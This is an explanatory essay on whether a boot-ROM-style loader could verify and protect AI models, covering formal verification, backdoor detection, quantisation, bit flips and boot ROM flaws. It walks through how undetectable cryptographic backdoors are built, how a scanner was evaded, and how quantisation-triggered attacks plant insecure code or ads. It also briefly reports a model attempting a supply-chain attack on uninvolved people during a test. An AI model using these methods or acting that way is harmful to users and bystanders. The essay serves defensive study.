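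Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers had between 68,000 and 76,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties when given 100 seconds for each. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases in which they could find a counterexample, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a program that reports "safe" without adequate proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 100,000 times as many weights as either vision transformer.

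How hard a network is to verify depends on the number of inputs that can vary as well as the number of weights. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 questions about image generators with up to 68 million weights, some containing transformers, because only five input numbers could change. Prompts can vary in far more ways.

One benchmark comes fairly close to a safety filter for text. Its two networks, with about 4,000 weights each, sort sentences into two classes. One was trained on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other on medical queries. The designers took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, converted them all to lists of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing those points. The verifier then had to determine whether the network assigned every point in the box to the correct class.

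Two verifiers settled all 1,080 of these questions. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662, although the designers had specially trained the networks to resist such changes. A failing point may not correspond to any real sentence, so the networks are probably more reliable on real sentences than on these boxes. Still, a loader that required this property would have refused both networks.

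Ladner and colleagues also recorded incorrect or unsupported answers. The winner gave one, Vibecheck in second place gave none, and NeuralSAT in fourth gave 94. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding tool. Because of rounding, two computers can calculate slightly different outputs from the same network, so in a borderline case the answer may depend on which computer runs it. A loader would need to know that the runtime's arithmetic matched the verifier's closely enough.

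### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A verifier needs an exact property to prove, but a loader might use a weaker check, such as looking for signs of a planted backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some networks no efficient test can find such signs, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

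In one hypothetical case, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor that responds to tiny changes in an application, such as the last few digits of the amount requested. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. The company can then charge applicants for telling them which digits to change.

One of their constructions can add a backdoor to any model at all, using the same kind of digital signature as secure boot:

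1. The attacker makes a private key and a public key, and builds the public key into the network along with a small circuit that checks signatures.
2. For each input, the circuit treats the least significant digits as a possible signature on the rest.
3. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so no amount of querying will reveal the backdoor. Seeing a few triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But this guarantee applies only to testers who can't see inside the model. A loader has access to the weights, and careful inspection of them might reveal the signature-checking circuit.

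Goldwasser and colleagues have two further constructions that defeat a tester who has both the weights and the training data. They apply to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone. Training sets only the output weights. In the version known as random Fourier features, hidden unit i computes

cos(2π(g_i · x + c_i))

where x is the list of inputs, g_i is a list of random numbers of the same length, c_i is a random shift, and g_i · x means multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up. The network takes a weighted sum of these cosines and answers "yes" if the sum is positive.

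An honest trainer draws each g_i from an ordinary bell curve. The attacker first chooses a secret small change s, then draws each g_i so that g_i · s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input therefore shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly a whole number of turns plus a half turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

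The attacker's numbers look like honestly drawn random ones to anyone who doesn't know s. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient method for telling them apart would solve continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers widely believe that no efficient method can solve those lattice problems. The other construction uses ReLUs instead of cosines and relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few variables in a large set of random data.

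So if those assumptions hold, no fast test, in a ROM or anywhere else, can be right about every neural network. It is less clear what this implies for a language model, which has many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether an attacker could do the same with other popular training methods.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a common type of attacker, one who can only poison the training data, can't install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn. This attacker adds examples that pair triggered inputs with bad answers, and the backdoor works only if training learns from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule.

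Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and the attacker's success at installing it rose with the defender's success at reconstructing it. Another rule was equivalent to a hard cryptographic problem, and neither side did better than chance. These results help someone investigating an attack after it happens, but they help a loader less, because it has no collection of triggered inputs to learn from. Kaneko also notes that attackers can avoid the limit by writing a cryptographic backdoor directly into a transformer's weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

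### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It might still be possible to disable a backdoor that a loader can't detect. One approach is to train the suspect model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoor can survive this. They also considered adding random noise to each input, which would disrupt a delicate trigger. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input, because an attacker who knows about the noise can make a larger change.

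A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), proves that complete removal is possible when the defender knows something about the form of the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the model gets it right for nearly all inputs but may have a backdoor. Instead of asking about x directly, the defender picks a random r, asks about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

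f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

Both questions look random, so neither is likely to contain a trigger, even if x does. Repeating this with several values of r and taking the median answer corrects occasional errors, but the defender never learns whether there was a backdoor.

The method works for weighted sums and some other mathematical functions because the answer to one question follows from the answers to others. Nobody knows a way to split "Is this email a scam?" into two random questions whose answers together give the original answer. The method also has to run each time the model answers, so it would belong in the runtime. The loader could at most require a runtime that uses it.

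### Scanners for ordinary backdoors

Most attackers don't use cryptography but fine-tune a model on examples containing a trigger phrase. This leaves traces in the weights, and scanners have become good at finding them in small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that never runs the model, which makes it well suited to a loader. It calculates a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger.

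Khilar fixed the rule before building the test backdoors, so the rule could not have been tailored to them. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, differ in several design features but have only around 360 million weights each. The sample of backdoors is also small. If the rule's true success rate were 81%, it would still succeed on all 14 about one time in 20.

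Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to evade the scanner. In all eight, the trigger token still ranked first at one or more of the places the scanner examined, but no longer ranked first overall. An improved scanner might use that remaining signal, though a more capable attacker might then find a way to remove it.

The main reason to doubt a scanner in a ROM is that anyone can obtain the device, copy the rule, and run it on their own computer against different versions of a model until a harmful one passes. Repeated testing of this kind doesn't help an attacker get past a signature check.

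Monitoring a model while it runs has given strong results on a wider range of backdoors. The method in *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights, measures how strongly normal conversations line up with those directions, and raises an alarm when an input falls outside the normal range. It caught between 93% and 100% of backdoor uses the first time they appeared, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Even at that rate, a service with a million prompts a day could face thousands of false alarms. The method also detects a backdoor only when somebody uses it, after the loader has finished.

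Another idea is to have a language model inspect the weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed the weights. Such a model would be much too big for a boot ROM, and the machine would have to load and trust it before using it to check anything else.

All of these scanners look for a hidden trigger. The roughly 7,000 models in Casper's count, which people openly fine-tuned to remove safeguards, will help with harmful requests without one.

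### Proofs that come with the program

A loader's job is easier if the supplier has to prove that the model is safe. Finding a proof can take a huge amount of work, while checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. In the ReLU example, somebody had to think of splitting the problem at b = 0.5. A checker that receives that hint only has to recompute the two limits, 16 and 20, and compare them with 20.

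Checking proofs suits a boot ROM. The rules of logic don't change when people invent new kinds of model, and checking a proof doesn't depend on how anyone found it. The checker can also be small, as people have written complete checkers for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, in a few hundred lines of code.

George Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea to ordinary software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). It works as follows:

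1. The owner of a machine publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may use only its own part of memory.
2. The supplier writes a program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The machine works out from the program's instructions exactly what statement the proof has to establish.
4. The machine checks that the attached proof establishes that statement. If it does, the program can run at full speed with no further supervision.

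Because of step 3, a supplier can't attach a valid proof about some other program. The machine also doesn't need a signature, because if an attacker changes the program on its way to the machine, the machine refuses to run it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program obeys the policy too. Unlike a signature, the proof shows something about what the program does.

The machine refuses any program that comes without a proof of safety, including many safe programs. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because the machine doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The theorems on undetectable backdoors don't rule it out either, because they apply to testers who have the weights and the training data, and an honest trainer could supply further evidence.

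Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that this evidence could be a proof that the trainer ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. Their attacker follows the algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so the client would also have to provide those numbers or require proof that the trainer drew them fairly. They warn that producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method also assumes that the client knows which algorithm to ask for, but many clients hire a company because they lack that knowledge.

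Another possibility is to check a proof about the finished network. The organisers of the verification competition hope eventually to require a proof for every "safe" answer. They already require a counterexample for every "unsafe" answer, and a checker can confirm it by running the network once. A proof of safety has to cover every case, so although each line would be simple to check, the proof may be nearly as long as the search that produced it, possibly trillions of lines.

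### Provably compliant hardware

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro extended the idea from programs to machines. They proposed "provably compliant hardware", which would carry out an action only after checking a proof that the action met a formal specification. Such an accelerator would refuse a model without a suitable proof. This is the most ambitious version of a boot-ROM-style gate for AI models, because it would enforce safety itself rather than someone's opinion that a model is safe.

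Large networks are too complicated to verify directly, so in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed replacing them with code that can be verified. An AI tool would work out what algorithm a trained network had learned and write it as ordinary code. People would then prove things about the code and run it in place of the network. In what he called a toy example, the tool produced a Python program from a network that had learned to add. A proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that never appeared in training. Tegmark also argued that artificial general intelligence should be illegal unless its makers can give quantitative limits on its risks, as drug companies must.

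Critics say that, unlike addition, the properties people care about most have no exact definition. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to base proofs on, and that even with such rules, a prover would need more accurate data about the state of the world than any system could realistically collect. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that advocates of formal proof have mostly dismissed them.

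In another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker said that one proposed safety proof would have required "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody yet knows what much of the RNA in the human body does. The speaker liked the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but didn't regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points and accepted that the slow spread of formal methods was some evidence of serious obstacles. But he thought the past was a poor guide. He expected that over the next decade, much more powerful adversaries would make strong guarantees more necessary, and AI systems with much greater mathematical ability would make those guarantees easier to get.

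He has been right about the mathematics. The team that verified the seL4 operating system kernel spent about 20 person-years on the proof and its tools, finishing in 2009. In 2026, groups of AI agents wrote machine-checked proofs of famous theorems in days or weeks. A manufacturer could now reasonably expect a proof that its boot ROM never starts a program without a valid signature. That guarantee concerns only the bits inside a chip, so Dickson's objections don't apply to it.

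Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the model. Mathematicians agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem meant long before anyone could prove it, but "This model will never help anyone make a nerve agent" has no such formal version. Its meaning depends on chemistry, on what the user already knows, and on what counts as help. Somebody could instead prove that the model follows a narrower rule, such as never outputting any of 500 listed recipes, but the model could still explain one of those recipes in different words.

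The statement to be proved may also be false. Users have found ways around the safeguards of many language models, and if a particular model's safeguards can be bypassed, no one can prove that they can't.

### Approval by testing

In practice, people decide whether a model is safe by giving it tasks and observing what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used methods of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to check four leading models for signs that they would sabotage research. They found no confirmed cases.

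The strength of a result like that depends on the number of tests and on how well they represent real use. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of prompts, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tests is

(1 − p)^n

A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure. So if a model passes them all, a tester can be fairly confident that it misbehaves on fewer than one prompt in 1,000. A service that handles a million daily prompts could still see hundreds of failures a day.

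A test result holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. A backdoor trigger of three random tokens has about 2 × 10^15 possible values, so testers who don't know the trigger will almost certainly never type it. They also won't see behaviour that depends on a situation they didn't think of. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's unaltered Mythos 5, with its usual cyber safeguards off, attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test.

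Developers can also fit a product to its test. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected when an official emissions test was under way and fully reduced pollution only during the test. Developers could game a fixed set of questions in a boot ROM in the same way, since anyone who extracted the questions could train a model to answer them well. The ROM's program also finishes long before the model starts running, so it could not question the model.

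Human testers can keep their questions secret, replace them when they leak, and spend weeks investigating an odd answer. This work has to happen before the loader runs, and the only result the loader receives is a signed hash.

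## Whether the model that was checked stays the model that runs

A loader checks the bytes it reads against an approved hash, but they can change during the check-to-use gap, the time between that check and the accelerator's use of them. This gap is short in Spoczynski and Melara's sample code, which reads the model file twice.

A much longer gap begins when loading ends. A language model reads its weights again for every token, so a server that loads a model in January and runs it until June will by then be using weights that nobody has checked for five months. A kernel can run that long too, but few people rewrite a running kernel, while many have good reasons to change a model. Spoczynski and Melara point out that slow hashing also encourages operators to store the result of a check and reuse it, and that result is no longer valid if anyone changes the weights afterwards.

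Weights can change after a load-time check in four ways, listed here in roughly the order they would happen:

1. The runtime converts or quantises the weights as it loads them.
2. The runtime merges an adapter into them.
3. The operator goes on training the model.
4. A fault or an attacker changes bits in memory.

### Quantising after the check

Many users quantise a model while loading it. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a few extra settings in the command that loads Llama 2 7B make the software round each weight to four bits, cutting the memory needed from about 26 gigabytes to 3.3. The rounded weights exist only in memory, so a loader that approves the model by hashing the downloaded file has not checked the weights the accelerator will use.

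The rounded model usually behaves much like the original, but nothing guarantees it. For example, the threshold unit that guards the safe requires both managers to approve when b is −1.1. If a two-bit format can store only 0, −0.75, −1.5 and −2.25, then b is rounded to −0.75, and either manager can open the safe alone. Testing all four inputs on the original file would not reveal this, because the error appears only after rounding. Every b between −1.125 and −0.375 rounds to −0.75, so a safe original and an unsafe one can produce identical copies.

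An attacker can arrange this. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described networks that became useless, or acquired a working backdoor, only when a user quantised them. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to language models with up to 7 billion weights. The tampered models behaved well at full precision, but after quantisation they wrote insecure code, refused harmless requests or inserted a brand such as McDonald's into their answers.

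For insecure code, the measure was the percentage of completions free of security flaws, in tests covering four kinds of Python vulnerability:

| Model | Before tampering | Tampered, full precision | Tampered, 8-bit | Tampered, 4-bit (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 | 26.6 |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 16.1 |
| Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 22.2 |

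At full precision, three of the four tampered models wrote safer code than the originals, so an approver who relied on test scores would have preferred them. General tests showed little sign of a problem. Phi-2 scored 56.8% on the MMLU knowledge test before tampering, 53.8% after it, and 51.1% in its harmful 8-bit form. A user could easily attribute that last drop to the normal loss of accuracy from quantisation.

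The software in those experiments used simple rounding. The GGUF files that people run in llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for home computers, are made by a more complex process, which adjusts the rounding to fit each block of weights. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that this added complexity does not prevent the attack. Across three models and nine GGUF variants, it reported gaps between full-precision and quantised behaviour of 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for planted content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. An attacker can target all nine variants with one full-precision model, and the volunteer who converts it for others has no reason to suspect anything.

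By January 2026 the effect was even stronger. Song and colleagues tested four models and reported that, after the models were quantised, the attack's success rate was 97.7% for getting harmful answers, 92.4% for inserting advertisements and 86.0% for causing needless refusals.

So the signature has to cover the form that runs. An approver can quantise the model first, test the result and sign that file, and the runtime can refuse to convert anything after the check. If the owner wants conversion at load time, the runtime can hash the rounded weights in memory and compare that hash with one the approver recorded after testing the same conversion. This works only if every machine rounds identically, and Liu and Tsai's trouble with compiler settings shows that machines don't always. Each converted form also needs its own tests, so a developer who supports all nine GGUF variants needs ten sets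 of results instead of one.

The signature should also cover the computation graph, which specifies the operations the model performs and their order. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in the graph that leave the weights unchanged, so a hash of the weights alone would not detect them. A signature in the OpenSSF format already covers all of a model's files, so checking it would detect such a change on disk.

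### Adapters and further training

Most adapters for language models use a method called LoRA. For each large array of weights W that it modifies, the adapter stores two thin arrays, B and A, and merging them gives

W(new) = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Adding their product to W can still change all 16.8 million, so the merged array has a new hash that the loader never checked.

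A runtime can avoid the merge by calculating W × x and B × (A × x) separately for each input x and adding the results. W then keeps its approved hash. But apart from rounding, the output is the same as after a merge, so the adapter needs approval either way.

Approving adapters one at a time isn't enough if users can combine them. If b starts at −1.5 again and two adapters each add 0.3, either one alone raises b to −1.2 and the safe still needs both managers, but together they raise b to −0.9 and one manager is enough. Twenty approved adapters allow more than a million combinations, not counting changes to their strengths.

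People who make pictures with AI already mix adapters this way. *LoRAtorio* (2025) describes a method for combining several adapters in an image generator and includes a test for weeding out bad ones. Two deliberately corrupted adapters stood out from five clean ones after a single pass through the model. One had memorised a single picture, and the other had learned a different subject from the one on its label. Neither was built to escape notice, so the result is weak evidence that the test would catch a malicious adapter. A strict approver would sign particular combinations, or allow only one adapter at a time.

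A fixed hash suits continued training even less, because training is meant to change the weights. Suppose training adds 0.01 to b every day, starting from −1.5. The hash changes on the first day, so a strict check would refuse the model even though the safe still works exactly as before. If the owner then exempts the model from the check, nothing will raise an alarm on day 51, when b reaches −0.99 and one manager can open the safe.

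*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests repeating attestation after each round of fine-tuning, so that each new model is tied to the verified state of its predecessor. An outsider could then trace any model back to an approved ancestor. But this is weak evidence that the model is safe, since the models without safeguards in Casper's count would also descend from reputable ones.

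*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model and can't watch the work. The company has to commit to a record of each block of work before it learns which blocks the customer will check. If it cheats on 1% of the blocks, 300 random checks have only about a 5% chance of missing them all. It is safer for the customer to wait until all the records are in before checking, since a company that saw checks during training might learn the pattern and cheat on blocks it expected to go unchecked.

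An audit like this can show that the company followed the agreed training procedure, but somebody still has to test the resulting model. The simplest arrangement is probably to train a separate copy, test and sign it, and load it as a new model. That rules out a model that learns continuously while people use it.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

A model in memory can also change without being retrained or converted. Computers and GPUs store each bit of main memory as an electric charge. In some memory chips, very intensive use of one row disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows and flips bits, a weakness known as Rowhammer. Researchers found it in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show it on a separate graphics card, the Nvidia RTX A6000, which Gan and Ghodsi also used to test Sentry.

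Five image classifiers labelled between 57% and 80% of test pictures correctly before a single bit was flipped. After either of the two most damaging flips, none labelled more than 0.12% correctly, which is about the score expected from guessing randomly among 1,000 labels. These were the worst results from 50 attempts per model. Two other flips made almost no difference, lowering average accuracy from 71.26% to 71.24% at worst.

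How much a flipped bit changes a weight depends on the bit's position. In a 16-bit weight of 0.05, flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies the value by 65,536, to about 3,276, while flipping the last bit of the fraction changes it by about 0.00003.

An owner would soon notice a classifier that guesses at random, but bit flips can also do subtler damage. In *ROBBIN*, Fei (2026) used them to plant a backdoor that worked on close to 90% of pictures containing the trigger, while accuracy on normal pictures stayed above 83%. Those were small image models in ordinary computer memory, not in a GPU. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes language models that stay fluent after the flips but give more wrong answers, which users could mistake for ordinary errors.

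In July 2025, Nvidia advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data, according to The Hacker News (2025). On the A6000, ECC can repair one flipped bit in each small piece of memory and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that it slows machine-learning work by 3% to 10% and takes up 6.5% of the memory, and noted that systems leave it off by default. *GPUBreach* (2026) gave another reason to turn it on, which is that without ECC an attacker could use a few flips to read and write anything in the GPU's memory, including every weight.

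ECC looked sufficient for about a year. Then Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in 2025. With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same piece of memory. On an A6000 with ECC on, about once an hour they caused an error that ECC couldn't repair, which disabled the GPU until it was reset. Three flips in the same piece of memory could make ECC silently "repair" the data to a wrong value. The researchers also took control of the host computer with ECC on.

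Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory, the type in Nvidia's leading data-centre accelerators, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. The largest models mostly run on data-centre hardware, so the demonstrated risk is greatest for workstations and for cheaper cards that several customers share.

In August 2026, OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarised Nvidia's updated guidance. Nvidia advises owners to keep ECC on, isolate the GPU from the host's memory, monitor error counts and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. Lin and colleagues also recommend stronger error correction, memory with better built-in defences, and memory integrity checks.

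### Rechecking while the model runs

Hashing the weights again while they are in memory would reveal a change from any of these causes. *FATCAT* (2026) recommends this after examining a physical attack on a robot. A single electromagnetic pulse during start-up made the robot behave dangerously until someone shut it down. The weights would have passed a check by the loader before the pulse, but a later check in memory could find the damage because it persists.

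*Crossfire* (2025) uses a similar check on graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules. It stores a 4-byte hash for each array of weights and uses it to detect tampering and to confirm that a repair worked. A hash this short would miss a random change only about once in 4 billion times. But an attacker who could write any weights could search for a harmful set with the same hash, so a security check needs the usual 32 bytes.

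At Sentry's best speed on a GPU, hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes about 1.6 seconds, so an hourly check would use 0.04% of the machine's time. Checking before every token would slow a model that normally produces 20 tokens a second to fewer than one. *SilentStriker* describes scanning billions of weights as prohibitively demanding, and on a small device it may be. *FATCAT* suggests less demanding compromises, such as hashing only the layers that matter most for refusing dangerous requests, or hashing when the machine is idle.

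With periodic checks, an altered model can run undetected for up to the full interval between them. If someone alters a model just after an hourly check, it will produce 72,000 tokens before the next one at 20 tokens a second. An attacker with full control of the memory could also restore the approved weights before each check, so the schedule has to be unpredictable.

Data can change even after a check made immediately before use. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes a checksum on a model's cached intermediate results. The main processor verifies the checksum and the GPU reads the data a moment later, so a bit flip between those two steps goes undetected. In April 2026, the researchers offered their patch to the developers of vLLM, a widely used runtime, who declined it because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

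### Checking every read

To close the gap completely, the accelerator has to check the data every time it reads them. Each check needs a stored value to compare against, and fetching these values from memory along with the weights takes time.

*SANAI* (2026) avoids the extra fetching by storing the check values inside the weights. It divides 8-bit weights into blocks of 16 and stores check bits in the lowest bit of 14 weights in each block. The check bits depend on the higher bits and on a secret that stays on the chip. Losing the lowest bit reduces precision very little in an 8-bit weight, but much more in the 4-bit weights that large models often use.

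*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a design from Brown University, solves that problem and is the fullest answer so far to the check-to-use gap. In the team's tests, overwriting low bits at fixed positions in a small model called TinyLlama raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 29.5%. SILK instead chooses which bits to change. Suppose four weights end in the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, and a secret rule requires an odd number of 1s among the first, second and fourth. Those three bits contain two 1s, so one of them has to flip, and the software picks whichever does the least harm. In the real design, the low bits of 512 weights must satisfy 36 such rules at once, which leaves a huge number of solutions to choose from. The software then adjusts later weights to compensate for the error. With this method, TinyLlama's perplexity rose by only 0.07%.

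The system works like this:

1. Before deployment, trusted software quantises the model and embeds the checks, using a secret key.
2. As weights arrive from memory, a guard circuit on the chip recalculates the check for each unit of 512 weights and compares it with the embedded one.
3. In the fastest setting, a unit can enter the computation once it and the next unit have both passed.
4. The results stay on the chip until a longer check on the whole segment, normally 32 units, has also passed. If that check fails, the chip discards the results.

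Embedding a check raises a puzzle, because writing the check into the low bits changes the data that it has to protect. Qi and colleagues get around this with a delay. The check for unit j depends on

the key, the high bits of unit j, the low bits of unit j − 1, and all earlier units.

Therefore, only the check for unit j + 1 protects the low bits of unit j, so each unit has to wait for the next. The longer check at the end protects the low bits of the last unit.

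SILK's drawbacks are small. Mean perplexity rose by less than 0.4% on each of the 4-bit models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion weights. Reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B took 0.41% longer with SILK's guard than with none, compared with 1.95% longer for a design that stores separate check values in memory. SILK's guard needs about 28% more logic area than that design's. Including its own memory, the guard is a quarter the size of the accelerator in the study, which was small. SILK suits data that the chip reads in order and is slow at fetching scattered pieces of weights. All the speed figures come from circuit simulations, since nobody has manufactured the chip.

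Qi and colleagues assume that an attacker controls everything outside the chip, including the memory and the wiring. They trust the circuits on the chip, the root of trust that supplies the keys, and the software that embeds the checks. SILK also protects intermediate results and the KV cache, but not against physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing or power use), attempts to stop the machine from working, or malicious models that somebody authorised. If an approver signed a model with hidden behaviour triggered by quantisation, SILK would protect the model from tampering with that behaviour intact.

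The security analysis assumes a different key for each device, which complicates approval. Two devices with the same model would hold slightly different low bits, so no single hash would match both. An approver would have to sign the model before the embedding step and then trust the embedding software, because the signature would not cover the version that runs.

### Costs, coverage and the boot ROM

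| | Check once at load | Recheck periodically | Check every read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | From about 2 seconds to 7 minutes per load for a 140-gigabyte model | The same again for each recheck | 0.4% to 1.1% more time for weights in SILK's simulations, plus a special circuit |
| Conversion, merging or training after the check | Missed | Found at the next recheck | Found when the chip next reads the weights |
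| Bit flips in memory | Missed | Found if still there at the next recheck | Found before any result leaves the chip |
| A harmful model that somebody approved | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Works on current hardware | Yes | Yes | No |

A machine could sensibly combine a load-time check with periodic rechecks. The load-time check is enough for a company that quantises before signing, merges nothing and has the GPU to itself. Periodic rechecks add protection with little overhead on a shared server or a device that outsiders can reach.

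All three still depend on a boot ROM or an equally trustworthy first program. A load-time check needs one to start the chain that keeps an owner or intruder from installing a runtime without the check. Periodic rechecks rely on the same chain to start the genuine checking program with the genuine list of hashes. The ROM can't stop an intruder who later takes over the kernel from switching that program off, so the program would be safer on a separate processor.

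A guard like SILK's is a circuit, so an intruder cannot switch it off by replacing the runtime. But it needs the right key and a correct description of which parts of memory hold the weights. SILK relies on trusted components for both, and the key comes from the hardware root of trust. On most chips, the root of trust starts from code in a boot ROM. Anyone who obtained the key through a flaw in that code could embed valid checks in any model.

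## Whether a check that cannot be changed can be trusted for years

A boot ROM's program has to be correct when the chip is made, because nobody can update it later. This protects the program from attackers, but it also stops the manufacturer from fixing it. MITRE, an American nonprofit, lists both risks in its public catalogue of design weaknesses. *CWE-1326* covers chips with a root of trust that someone can rewrite. If the boot code is in flash memory, an attacker can overwrite it with a flash programmer. If the code is in ROM but the public key is in flash, the attacker can replace the key instead. *CWE-1310* covers ROM code that nobody can patch after a flaw is found.

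One remedy is a ROM that accepts authenticated patches, but MITRE rates this as only moderately effective. Some part of the ROM has to confirm that a patch is genuine before applying it, and nobody can patch that part. If the patch check takes up 2 kilobytes of a 20-kilobyte program, the manufacturer can repair the other 18, but an attacker who defeats the check can install patches too.

### Four permanent flaws

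Since 2018, researchers have published ways to bypass the boot ROMs in chips from Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and Qualcomm, although all four companies had strong commercial reasons to get the code right.

| Chip | Kind of flaw | Access needed | Time from first sale to publication | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Tegra X1, in the Nintendo Switch | Coding mistake in USB recovery code | Possession of the console at power-on | About 1 year after the Switch's launch | Factory patches, for new consoles only |
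| Xbox One processor, 2013 model | Processor makes errors when its power supply is disturbed | Possession and hardware modifications | More than 12 years | None |
| Apple A12 and A13 | Fault in the USB controller, plus a wrong memory setting in the ROM | Possession, with the device in a repair mode | Nearly 8 years and nearly 7 years | None; later chips have the right setting |
| Seven Qualcomm chip series | Mistake in USB recovery code that allows writing anywhere in memory | A few minutes' possession | More than 10 years for the oldest | None; Qualcomm promised to correct future chips |

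Nobody forged a signature in any of these cases. Three of the flaws involved the USB connection used to repair a dead device, which is a reason to keep repair functions out of the ROM. But the designers of AEGIS recognised that without a repair function, a single damaged file can disable a machine.

The Switch also shows why manufacturers don't leave a way to patch the ROM. According to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018), the security researcher Kate Temkin found that the Tegra's ROM accepts small patches in the factory but none afterwards. By July 2018, new consoles without the flaw were reportedly on sale. TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* attributes the repair to short patches stored in the processor's fuses, which are bits that can change only once. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch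 Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* adds that the factory blows another fuse to prevent further changes. Leaving that fuse intact might have let Nintendo repair the nearly 20 million vulnerable consoles already in use, but it might also have let attackers write their own patches.

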